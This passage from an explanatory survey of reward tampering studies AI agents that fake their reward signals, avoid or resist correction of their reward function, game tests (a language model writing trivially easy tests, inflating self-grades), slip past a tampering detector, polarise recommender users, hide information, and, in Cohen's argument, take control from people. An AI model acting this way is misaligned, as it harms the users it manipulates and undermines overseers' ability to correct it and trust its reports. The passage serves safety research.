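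This reply implies, as Cohen accepts, that far-sighted agents of moderate ability will do little visible tampering. Such agents are too weak to resist people, so they have a reason not to tamper where people would see it and switch them off. Their good behaviour is therefore only weak evidence against the argument, which makes the argument hard to test before an agent is strong enough to be dangerous.

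### The six assumptions and the objections to them

Cohen and colleagues make six assumptions. The first four imply that the agent will run the test with the paper and so tamper with its reward channel. The last two are needed only for the conclusion that the agent takes control from people.

| Assumption | Objection that denies it |
| --- | --- |
| A sufficiently advanced agent thinks of explanations for what it observes at least as well as a person does. | Training may produce agents that never think about where reward comes from. |
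| It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them. | A very pessimistic agent would avoid anything untried. |
| It has no large built-in bias towards the explanation its designers intended. | For some tasks the intended explanation is far simpler. |
| A test that separates the two explanations costs little. | To a myopic agent, even a short test is expensive. |
| If no theoretical argument rules something out, an agent with enough kinds of action can probably do it. | Designers could seal the agent in, so that theory does rule it out. |
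| A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win. | Other advanced AI systems could defend people. |

The broadest objection is that training may produce agents with no interest in reward, in which case the argument might not apply to trained systems at all. Cohen responds with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds of each game working out what scores points, and he sees no real difference between doing that and working out where reward comes from. This is persuasive for agents that must discover their task as they go, but less so for an agent that does the same task every day and doesn't need to understand why it is rewarded.

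Cohen himself gave the best counterexample to the assumption about bias. For a program that has only ever dealt with chess, "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler explanation than "I am on a planet called Earth, where a computer is simulating a chess game and will send me a number." Such a program would not test the second explanation, and it would have almost no way to do so, because it can only move chess pieces. But an agent that works with cameras and computers already needs to understand them, so the idea that its reward comes from a camera adds little complexity. The assumption is therefore more plausible for the broad, practical jobs that people would most like to hand over.

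Cohen also designed an agent that breaks the assumption about rational learning. It considers several plausible models of the world, judges each plan by whichever model predicts the worst result, and asks a human mentor to act when every plan looks bad. It wouldn't cover its camera, because at least one of its models would predict a terrible result. Cohen doubts that anyone would build such an agent by accident.

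*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), an earlier paper also co-written by Cohen, proposes sealing a human operator in a room with the computer. The agent cares only about the reward it receives before the operator opens the door, so it might manipulate the operator but has nothing to gain from events outside. The drawback is that the only useful output to leave the room is what the operator remembers.

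Cohen argues that people can't count on other AI systems to defend them if those systems also maximise reward. A stronger agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all the defenders in return for standing aside, and he sees no reason for them to refuse. This argument is strong when every system involved is a reward maximiser and believes the offer. It doesn't apply to a defender that imitates people, for example, because such a system isn't trying to maximise reward.

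### Learning from rewards that may be false

A natural response is to build an agent that treats its rewards as evidence of what people want, instead of maximising them. Such an agent would not aim to fake the evidence. Everitt and Hutter (2016) proposed an agent of this kind, which learns a utility function from reward, and constrained its actions to remove the incentive to wirehead. But an agent can also end up with false rewards without aiming to get them.

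Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe a household robot that finds it gets the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, because water short-circuits its reward sensor. They extend the Markov decision process (MDP) so that each state has a true reward and an observed reward, with a corruption function that turns the true reward into the observed one. They score agents by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than one that knew everything from the start.

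Their first result is a "no free lunch" theorem. If any true reward is possible and any corruption is possible, then no agent can guarantee a regret less than half that of the worst possible agent. The robot might suspect the shower and bake cakes instead, but it can't rule out that the reward for cakes is the false one. The assumptions remove any connection between the reward the robot observes and the true reward. A designer therefore has to assume something about which rewards are reliable, however clever the agent is.

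Treating reward as evidence doesn't protect an agent in the worst case. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues limit the number of corrupt states, make good states plentiful, and let the agent move freely and stay in any state. They then compare an agent that maximises observed reward with one that maximises its best estimate of true reward. In the worst case, both do almost as badly as possible. With 100 states, either can lose 0.99 of a possible 1 at every step. The second agent aims for true reward, but it has to settle on some observed reward as the best sign of it, and the state that shows that reward may be corrupt.

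An ordinary reinforcement learner learns the reward of a state only by being there, so it gets no evidence against a reading that is too high. Suppose a robot works in a kitchen and a lobby, each of which is truly worth 0 or 1, and it knows that readings are false in at most one of the two rooms. It gets 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the lobby. Both readings may be true, or both rooms may be worth 0, or both may be worth 1, so the robot can't tell whether the lobby is better. Now suppose that in each room the robot also receives a reading for the other room, and that it gets the same values in both places, 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the lobby. If either value were wrong, readings would be false in both rooms, which the robot knows is not the case. It can therefore be certain that the lobby is better.

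Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues use the term decoupled feedback for information about a state's reward that the agent can receive in other states. They prove that an agent that wants true reward will eventually lose almost nothing per step if it can learn about each state either from a state known to be safe or from enough different states that the true readings outnumber the false ones. Without a known safe state, if up to three states can give false readings, the agent needs at least seven. Careful human evaluations that a robot receives back in the laboratory could meet the condition. Stories about what people value could also meet it, because a robot can hear about any situation from almost anywhere.

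Watching people act is a borderline case, since their choices mostly show the value of what is within their reach. Cohen raises a related difficulty in the Hear This Idea interview. An agent that infers people's goals from recordings of their actions might conclude that their goal was to have human-like actions recorded, and it could then take over the recorder.

The theorem assumes that false readings depend on where the agent is, so it covers a wet sensor but not a supervisor who is wrong about the same thing everywhere. It also applies only to an agent whose goal is true reward. An agent that maximises observed reward would still stand in the shower, even if it learned from richer feedback exactly which readings were false.

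A small experiment in the same paper tested a simple program of that second kind. The researchers ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from experience how much reward each action leads to, on a grid of 25 tiles. Some tiles had a true reward of 0.9. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. Over 100 runs of a million steps each, Q-learning averaged an observed reward of 0.924 but a true reward of only 0.0092, because it found the corrupt tile and stayed there. An alternative agent that chose at random among all the tiles with high observed reward averaged 0.915 in observed reward and 0.765 in true reward, although its results varied widely because it sometimes picked the corrupt tile. Q-learning did not need a theory of its sensors or a plan to deceive anyone. But the grid already contained a false reward that was easy to reach, so the experiment did not test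 whether such a program would work to create one.

### Goals about a model of the world

Hibbard's proposal to define an agent's goal over its model of the world is also his reply to the delusion box. In *Model-based Utility Functions* he tests the idea on a miniature world with three true-or-false variables. The agent can observe two of them, and at each step it scores a point if it correctly guesses the third. The variables follow a fixed pattern, except for a 1% chance at each step that one of them flips. The agent also has a delusion box, which lets it set its own observations to any values.

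During training, the agent learns how this world works, including that it stops seeing real observations when it sets its own. It then chooses actions by their expected score under the model it learned. Hibbard proves that it won't use the box, because it would lose track of the pattern and its guesses would get worse. The chance that no flip has occurred falls to about 60% after fifty steps. He reaches the same conclusion in a second example, where the agent can directly observe the variable that matters.

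The proof depends on the agent taking its own actions into account as well as its observations. A robot that remembers putting up the photograph can work out that seeing ten clean tiles on its camera isn't evidence that the real tiles are clean. If its utility depended only on the pictures, it couldn't discount them. The proof therefore doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau, whose goal seeker has a goal defined only on observations.

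Hibbard acknowledges that he offers two examples rather than a proof for a broad class of agents. He also notes that in a world without chance events, an agent that had learnt an accurate model would gain nothing by continuing to observe, so it would lose its reason to keep its observations accurate. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that the method needs an accurate model, but adds that an agent without one will have simpler problems. For example, a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer is in danger before wireheading becomes a concern.

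Attaching the goal to the right part of the model is harder. The designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learnt anything, so they can only describe that part and have the agent match the description to its model later. In the miniature world, the description is "the variable that isn't observed", and only one variable fits. Hibbard suggests that for real agents the description might include text, images and recordings.

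The cleaning robot's designers want "clean tile" to refer to the floor in the robot's model, and they supply a thousand labelled pictures from the wall camera. In every picture, the tiles that were clean also looked clean to the camera. The robot's model contains both the state of the floor and the camera image, and the labels fit either one. If "clean tile" refers to the floor, the robot expects the photograph to leave it with no clean tiles, so it keeps sweeping. If it refers to the image, the robot expects the photograph to give it ten clean tiles, so it tapes the photograph up. A commenter on *Save the princess*, a LessWrong post about AIXI and utility, made the related objection that the agent selects models for how well they predict its sensory inputs, and a model can do that well while getting the utilities wrong.

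Hibbard's reply removes the motive for tampering if the goal actually refers to the world. Hibbard avoids Cohen's argument by denying that the agent has to learn its goal from a signal it can interfere with. Cohen told Hear This Idea that he had seen no convincing way to turn a sentence such as "make the world better" into a program that chooses actions accordingly, though he didn't consider it impossible. Until someone finds one, designers will have to show the agent its goal with examples, which reach it through its sensors.

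## Which designs give an agent a reason to tamper

An agent may have to learn its goal from signals it can interfere with, but its designers choose how those signals affect its reward. Everitt and colleagues compared several such designs by drawing a causal diagram of each and checking for ways that tampering could benefit the agent. They expect a capable enough agent to get around most locks and encryption, so they looked for designs that give it no reason to tamper even if it can.

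### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows. Square nodes stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the utility it maximises (here, its reward), and round "chance" nodes for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow always ends at a decision and means that the agent knows the value of the node where the arrow starts when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

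The cleaning robot's diagram starts with a square for its action. Solid arrows lead from the square to the floor, the lens and the counting program. The floor and the lens each have an arrow to the picture, and the picture and the program each have an arrow to the reward. A dotted arrow runs from the picture to the robot's next action. One more node, the number of people in muddy shoes, has an arrow to the floor but none coming from the robot. The robot can therefore affect its reward by three routes:

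- action → floor → picture → reward
- action → lens → picture → reward
- action → program → reward

The designers want it to use only the route through the floor.

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) turned this way of reading a diagram into a formal test. An agent can have an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable only if a path of arrows leads from its decision to that variable and on to its utility. An older definition required only that the agent would benefit from controlling the variable. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that this gave a chess program an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so. The new test also requires that the agent be able to affect the variable. The cleaning robot would benefit from fewer muddy shoes but can't affect them, so it has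 no control incentive there.

The test is based on a definition that compares the agent's best plan with a hypothetical case in which one variable has the value it would have had under a different action. The agent's other effects on the world stay the same. If this change would alter the expected utility of every optimal plan, the agent has a control incentive on that variable. Suppose the robot's best plan is to tape a photograph of ten clean tiles over the lens, which gives it a count of ten for a dirty floor. If the lens were clear, as it would have been had the robot swept, but the floor were still dirty, the count would be zero. The robot therefore has a control incentive on the lens.

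For an agent that makes a single decision, which can be the choice of a whole policy, Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that an incentive requires a path in the diagram. A path shows only that an incentive is possible, because the diagram contains no numbers. The test also can't compare the strength of two incentives, and it doesn't cover side effects. For example, a robot may wake the neighbours whenever it sweeps, even though it has no incentive to control their sleep. And if the designers leave out an arrow because they don't realise that the robot can reach the lens, the test will wrongly show no incentive to tamper with it.

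Designers can also use the test to find a better objective. Everitt, Carey and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts to maximise clicks. The posts can change the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, so the system may have an incentive to shift them. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts. Shifting the user's opinions would then no longer affect the reward, provided the model predicts what the user would have clicked on before the earlier posts had any effect.

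### Changing the program or its input

Everitt and colleagues model both tampering with the reward function and tampering with its input in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds. The reward function gives +1 or −1 for each diamond and each rock in the goal area, and the agent can switch these values by standing on certain tiles. The values start out reversed, so that rocks earn reward, but the agent can correct them by visiting the user's tile. The best policy for an ordinary reinforcement learner is to set both values to +1 and collect both rocks and diamonds.

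The agent would also be tampering if it walked around the user to avoid the correction, because the designers were relying on it to visit the user. Similarly, the cleaning robot could tamper with its program without touching the code, by hiding on the evening when the manager comes to fix a mistake. *Causal Machine Learning*, a 2022 survey, separates rewriting the code, which it calls wireheading, from influencing the people who train the reward function, which it calls feedback tampering. Everitt and colleagues group them together because both leave the agent with a reward function its designers didn't intend.

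In one model of input tampering, the agent sees only four tiles at a time and can add fake diamonds to its own view that stay there as it moves. It gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

The two problems need different remedies because a reward function is a program that an agent can run on imagined situations. The cleaning robot can run its counting program on any picture it can imagine, but it can't do the same with its camera, which responds only to what is actually in front of it.

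### Judging plans by the current program

An ordinary agent judges a plan by the rewards it expects to receive, including any that come from a program it has altered. Write Sₜ for the state of the world at time t and Θₜ for the program in force then. At time k, the agent maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

Under current-reward-function optimisation, or current-RF optimisation, it judges every future state by the program it has now:

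R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on agents that can rewrite all of their own code. Suppose the cleaning robot can spend one step changing its program to report ten whatever the floor looks like. An ordinary reward maximiser would do so, because this earns as much as the photograph and more than mopping. A current-RF robot scores that plan with its existing program, which gives the unswept floor zero at every step, so it fetches the mop instead. Its action can no longer affect the reward by changing the program, because the reward is calculated with today's program, which is already fixed when the robot acts.

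In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe an experiment in a grid where the agent can push around the words that state the rules. Diamonds earned reward at first, but there were more rocks than diamonds. An ordinary learner soon learned to push the reward word so that rocks earned reward, and then collected rocks. The current-RF (reward function) agent learned separately how to gather rocks and how to gather diamonds, and pursued whichever the current rule rewarded. It didn't tamper, and it was much better at collecting diamonds than the ordinary learner, although it received less reward.

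This design still leaves the question of what the robot does when somebody else wants to change the program. If it takes into account that tomorrow's robot will follow tomorrow's program, a longer path appears:

action → tomorrow's program → tomorrow's action → floor → score under today's program

An agent that plans in this way has a reason to preserve its reward function, as Omohundro argued. Everitt and colleagues call such an agent "TI-considering". TI stands for time-inconsistency, a change of plan caused by a change of objective. In the grid that starts with the wrong values, this agent leaves the switches alone but also avoids the user, so it keeps collecting rocks.

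A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as though its current program will choose all its later actions. The robot in the earlier example can keep eight tiles clean on each of two days, unless the manager resets it tonight to polish windows. A TI-considering robot expects 16 if it prevents the reset and 8 if it doesn't. A TI-ignoring robot expects 16 either way, because it assumes it will be sweeping tomorrow. It therefore has no reason to stop the manager, and it has a reason not to if doing so would take time away from sweeping. In the grid, this agent lets the user correct it and gathers diamonds.

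The false assumption has drawbacks. A TI-ignoring robot might take up the carpet today because it expects to put it back tomorrow. It also has no reason to protect its program from accidental damage. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it is more important for the agent to protect its reward function or for people to be able to change it. They cite work suggesting that Q-learning may naturally produce TI-ignoring agents, and that some versions of SARSA, a related algorithm that learns from the actions it actually takes next, may produce TI-considering ones.

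Both designs assume that the program affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the program scores the world rather than later versions of itself. If people could read the agent's program and trusted agents that had a certain goal, the agent might have a reason to adopt that goal. The TI-considering design also assumes that the program contains no useful information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might change the program just to learn from the user's reaction.

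Even when all these assumptions hold, current-RF optimisation doesn't remove the agent's reason to tamper with its camera input. If the current reward function scores images, it will give a photograph of ten clean tiles, placed in front of the lens, the same score of ten as it gives ten clean tiles.

### Learning a goal that the agent can't change

A TI-ignoring agent accepts corrections but doesn't plan for them. Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that expect to learn more about their goal and plan accordingly. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows that if such an agent can influence what it learns, it may choose a plan that is certain to be worse by every reward function it might end up with. Suppose a day's work would leave eight clean tiles and three polished windows, after which the robot would read a settings form under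 which only windows count. The robot could instead spend some of the day changing the form so that only tiles count, and finish with seven clean tiles and two polished windows. It would have done worse at both jobs, but it would score seven instead of three.

One remedy is for the robot to maximise what the manager really wants and to treat the manager's instructions as evidence of it. Nothing the robot does can change what it is trying to learn, so it no longer has a reason to tamper with its reward function. However, it gains an incentive to make the evidence more informative, if necessary by harassing the manager for answers. The designers must also specify how instructions relate to wishes, and the robot can't check that specification against experience because it never observes the wishes themselves. If the specification is wrong, the robot may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

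Another remedy is for the robot to predict which program it would have ended up with if it had followed some harmless policy, such as waiting at the manager's desk, and then maximise reward under that program. Hiding from the manager gains it nothing, because the hypothetical robot didn't hide. The robot can learn to make this prediction from experience, as long as the manager would change the program for the same reasons in both cases. But if the manager sees the robot scratching the floor and changes the program to stop it, the robot may ignore the change, because it wouldn't have scratched the floor while waiting at the desk.

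### Basing reward on beliefs

To deal with the photograph on the lens, Everitt and colleagues first consider a reward function that depends on everything the agent has observed and done. Such a function could in principle reward the robot only while it follows one approved list of actions. That would prevent tampering, but anyone who could write the list could program the robot to follow it and wouldn't need a reward.

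Their more practical remedy develops Hibbard's idea of defining the goal over the agent's model of the world. The reward function reads the agent's beliefs instead of the latest picture, so a robot that remembers taping up the photograph gets no reward for it. This removes the direct arrow from picture to reward, but the picture still affects the reward through the robot's beliefs. The graphical test therefore can't clear the design without assuming that those beliefs follow the real floor and that the reward function reads them correctly. If it reads them incorrectly, the robot might find a state of mind that earns reward as if it were belief in a clean floor.

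Reading beliefs correctly becomes harder as the agent learns. Suppose one version of the robot's model stores 90% confidence that a tile is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the earlier version would then reward the robot for believing the tile is dirty. An agent that foresees this has a reason to prevent changes to its model, including improvements, unless its reward function changes to match. The TI-ignoring approach removes that incentive too, so Everitt and colleagues suggest combining belief-based rewards with TI-ignoring current-RF optimisation. The combination doesn't correct a badly chosen reward function.

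### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that uses reward to learn about an unknown utility function. They show that treating reward as evidence doesn't by itself remove the reason to tamper. Suppose a chess program assigns a probability of 2/3 that its designers want it to win and 1/3 that they want it to lose. It can reach a neutral position, which is worth 0 either way, or it can lose, which is worth −1 if they want a win and +1 if they want a loss. It can also fix its reward reading at any value. If it loses and fixes the reading at 1, it creates evidence that will convince it that its designers wanted a loss, which is the easier goal to achieve. It therefore expects a utility of 1 from this plan. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent always makes the same choices as an ordinary reward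 maximiser.

They solve this by restricting the agent's actions. For each action, the agent predicts the reading it will see. It also predicts the reward that its candidate utility functions would give, weighted by their probabilities. It may take the action only if the two predictions agree. Suppose the chess program plans to lose and fix the reading at 1. It is certain to see a 1, but its candidate utility functions give only a 1/3 chance of that reward, so the rule forbids the plan. If the program leaves the reading alone, losing is worth (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position. The agent can still change its mind when it sees new evidence, but it can't choose an action knowing in advance which utility function the evidence will favor.

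In a simulation with 20 states, some of which falsified the reward, an ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state that falsely gave the maximum reward. Under most settings, the rule left the restricted agent only honest states to choose from. The designers didn't have to list the forms of tampering, but they had to make sure that the two predictions agree whenever the reading is honest. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this in general. In the simulation, they used two states they knew to be honest. Their proof covers an agent that takes a single action and receives a single reward.

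### Asking about one action and taking another

All these remedies were designed for agents that plan with a model of the world or keep explicit beliefs about their goal. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed a change that works with standard training methods for neural networks. The agent learns from approval, a supervisor's score for how good an action is, including its later effects. The supervisor has already considered those effects, so the agent needs to maximise only the next score.

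In ordinary approval training, the supervisor scores the action the agent just took, so an action that tampers with the score can raise its own rating. Under decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It takes one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the supervisor's answer.

Suppose the cleaning robot is equally likely to sweep, which deserves a score of 8, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the score the robot receives.

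| Action taken | Action asked about | Score deserved | Score received |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sweep | Sweep | 8 | 8 |
| Sweep | Press button | 0 | 0 |
| Press button | Sweep | 8 | 18 |
| Press button | Press button | 0 | 10 |

Ordinary approval training uses only the rows where the two actions match, so the robot learns to prefer the button (10) to sweeping (8). Decoupled training uses all four rows. Sweeping then averages 13 and the button averages 5, so the robot learns to sweep. The difference of 8 is the same as it would be without tampering, because the extra 10 is equally likely to be added to the feedback on either action.

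The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every answer. It fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the score only for questions about those actions. If the button added 20 to answers about the button and nothing to the rest, answers about it would average 10, which is higher than sweeping. If the robot pressed it only a tenth of the time, they would average 2, which is lower than sweeping. Uesato and colleagues suspect the method may still work when such actions are rare enough, but they don't prove it.

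The researchers tested the method in a three-dimensional simulated world where agents collected apples. Small apples were worth 1, and a large one behind a locked door was worth 10. The simulation stored each feedback score as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push, carry or throw. They counted an episode as tampering if the score the agent saw ever differed from the true one by more than 10. They trained versions based on Q-learning and on policy gradients, which directly adjust the probability of each action.

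| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning from rewards that can't be corrupted | 6% | 14.8 |

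An agent with nothing to gain from moving the blocks still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, so decoupled policy gradients did as well as anyone could expect. But approval without decoupling accounted for most of the improvement over ordinary learning. Agents trained that way tampered when they came across a block on the way to an apple, but didn't seek blocks out. The approval came from a network that had already learned the task from true rewards, and human supervisors would seldom be as accurate.

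The detector fired in 98% of the episodes of an ordinary agent that was new to it. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without setting it off in 46% of episodes.

### Later tests, including language models

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) adapts the idea behind current-RF optimisation to neural networks that play simple games and control simulated robots. When the agent gets a surprising reward, it trains two temporary copies of itself, one that learns from the experience and one that doesn't. It scores both copies' behaviour by its current estimate of reward, and discards the experience if the copy that learned from it scores worse. In seven tasks, the agent performed about as well as one trained on the true reward, while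 ordinary learners exploited flaws the researchers had built into the tasks.

The method needs some early experience that contains no tampering, and without it the agent behaves like an ordinary learner. An agent that kept its early estimate of reward fixed did as well as the agent given true rewards in five of the seven tasks, so the clean data probably accounts for much of the benefit. In one task, a bucket makes every tile look like a watered tomato, much like the photograph on the lens. The method worked there only when the researchers gave the agent a model that tracked the real tomatoes. This fits the theory, because judging plans by the current reward function doesn't prevent tampering with its input.

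Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, compared ways of rewarding two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models answered a question and then graded their own answer from 0 to 1. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. On a summarising task, grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't.

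The difference between those figures is evidence that the link to reward caused much of the inflation, since the two conditions used the same prompts. The remaining 0.55 is harder to interpret because Africa and Ting measured accuracy on this task by overlap with the wording of a reference summary, and a good summary can score low. On tasks with a clearer outside measure, such as arithmetic and judging whether film reviews were positive, models whose grades didn't affect their reward showed almost no inflation. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether people deploy it.

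Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (*MONA*, 2025) tested a training method of the same name on the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, and used causal influence diagrams to explain which incentives it removes. The model first wrote tests for a programming problem, then code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, so its measured reward rose while its code did badly on better tests. MONA rewards each step separately and adds an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The reward for passing the tests therefore no longer teaches the model to write easy ones. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but wrote better code. The method can't prevent a trick that earns reward within a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues note that the model still has an incentive to make a human overseer think well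 of what it is about to do.

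## Influencing the people who give the feedback

A system can raise the grades a person gives it without doing better work if it changes what the person sees or what the person wants. The cleaning robot could sweep only the tiles outside the manager's door, or it could keep telling the manager that a slightly dusty floor looks more welcoming. Neither plan touches the camera or the counting program. The robot needs only abilities that its job already gives it, such as moving around and sending messages, and a reward that depends on how the manager reacts:

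action → what the manager believes or wants → feedback → reward

A path like this makes an incentive possible under the control-incentive test. Designers can't easily remove the path, because a useful assistant has to affect people and their feedback has to depend on what they think.

### Recommenders that change their users

Researchers have studied this most in recommender systems, which choose the articles, posts or videos that a person sees. A recommender that predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change in an algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. Such a shift can be desirable, as when a collision alarm leads drivers to avoid the crashes it predicts.

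In their terms, an incentive is present if a behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner would never learn the behaviour, however long it trained. They tested whether changing the training method could reveal a hidden incentive, using a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. They set the discount rate to 0, which gives future rewards no weight, so the agent should never cooperate.

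Ordinary policy-gradient learners behaved as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations the agents often cooperated, even though the researchers had not changed the reward or the discount rate, because an agent that had just cooperated had a higher score and was copied more often. Q-learning also kept cooperating in three of five runs without population-based training. Its last move was usually the same as its present one, so its value estimate for cooperation included rewards that came from earlier cooperation.

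Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Showing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked the top article came back less often. In 20 matched pairs of runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and narrowed the audience faster. At equal accuracy, this training caused extra change only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't exploit the effect. To counter this, the researchers moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner received the benefit of its influence. This worked well in the game but failed in the news service.

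*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) considers recommenders designed to plan ahead, unlike the previous ones, which were supposed to ignore the future. In its example, two students, Alice and Bob, click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicks because his friends are in the photographs. The system has identical records of both, so a full model needs another variable for each person's actual interests. Those interests affect later clicks, and recommendations can change them. User tampering means using recommendations to influence a person's interests in order to get more reward.

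Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish user tampering from tampering with the reward function, because the rule that gives one point per click stays the same. The user is part of the world that the system acts on. Most remedies for a corrupted reward function therefore don't carry over to user tampering. They assume that the quantity the agent might tamper with has no other effect on the world, but people's interests affect what they click. Rewarding predicted clicks, as Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggested, could still work, but a person who became interested in politics on their own would keep getting articles chosen for their old tastes.

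Their simulation has five users and three news sources: left-wing, centrist and right-wing. A "strong left" user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Articles from the opposing side raise the chance that users with a political leaning click on their own side's, to a maximum of 75%. The recommender, a Q-learning program, makes 30 recommendations to each user. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of its recommendations to identify their leanings, showed them mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter, and then switched to left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist, whom it couldn't polarise, mostly got centrist articles.

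A rough calculation shows why recommending right-wing articles first can increase total clicks. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks from the strong-left user on average. If seven right-wing articles were enough to push the user to the limit, those seven would get an average of 0.7 clicks and the remaining 23 articles would get 17.25, for a total of about 18.

The actual advantage seems to have been smaller. A crude rule that recommended at random for the first third, then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly settled on polarising users when a gentler policy was available. They built the polarising effect into the simulation. Their result is good evidence that a standard algorithm can find and use such an effect, but not of how large the effect is in a real news feed.

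### When a helpful assistant hides information

A recommender that seeks more clicks has a different goal from its users. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) asks whether an assistant would ever hide information from a person whose goal it shares completely. In an assistance game, a human and an assistant receive the same reward, but at first only the human knows what it depends on. In the partially observable version, each may see things that the other can't. The assistant interferes with the human's observations if it takes an action that gives the human less information than another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward.

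Such an assistant often has good reason to be open. Suppose it tries to install some software, with a 50% chance of success, and the human then decides whether to run an experiment that is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a report, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human doesn't run it and gets 0. With a report, the human runs it only if the installation worked, and gets 0.5 on average. The assistant therefore turns on error reporting. An assistant that maximised the human's approval could have a reason to leave it off.

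Emmons and colleagues find three situations in which an assistant that shares the human's goal still has an incentive to hide something. In one, the assistant has private knowledge and can't send messages. A human is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with the rest of the system, so it removes the others. The incentive disappears if the assistant can send a message, or if it knows nothing that the human doesn't. Even without messages, a human who knows the assistant's habit learns something from the shortened list that they couldn't learn from the full one.

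In another situation, the assistant will later have to choose between a graphics computer and an ordinary one on the human's behalf, so it needs to learn which the human prefers. Only two ordinary computers are available now. The assistant can mislabel one of them as a graphics computer and see which the human picks. It no longer has an incentive to do this if it and the human can exchange messages, or if the human is willing to signal the preference by choosing between the two ordinary computers.

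The remaining reason is human error. Put in terms of the office, suppose the manager has to choose between two cleaning fluids. One is better than the other by either 7 or 1, with equal chances, and the robot knows which and by how much. It can hand over a full report or a short note that names the better fluid without giving the size of the difference. The manager makes more mistakes when less seems to be at stake, and picks the better fluid with probability

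e^(βd) / (e^(βd) + 1)

where d is the difference in value that the manager expects and β measures how reliably the manager chooses. A manager who reads the note expects a difference of 4, the average of 7 and 1. With β at 1, the results are:

| What the manager reads | Expected difference | Chance of choosing the better fluid | Average benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short note | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |
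| Full report, large difference | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Full report, small difference | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Full report, average of both cases | | | 3.86 |

The note is slightly better because it prevents many mistakes when the difference is small and causes only a few when it is large. Surprisingly, the robot prefers the note only if β is above about 0.77, so a very unreliable manager should get the full report. The advantage disappears for a manager who never makes mistakes. It also depends heavily on the model of error, in which the manager chooses the wrong fluid 27% of the time after reading that the other one is better. A real manager would probably choose wrongly less often with a clearly written report.

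In all these cases, hiding information benefits the human by definition. Emmons and colleagues point out that an assistant with somewhat different goals might do so in ways that harm the human, so we can't tell from the hiding alone whose interests the assistant serves.

### Training language models on users' approval

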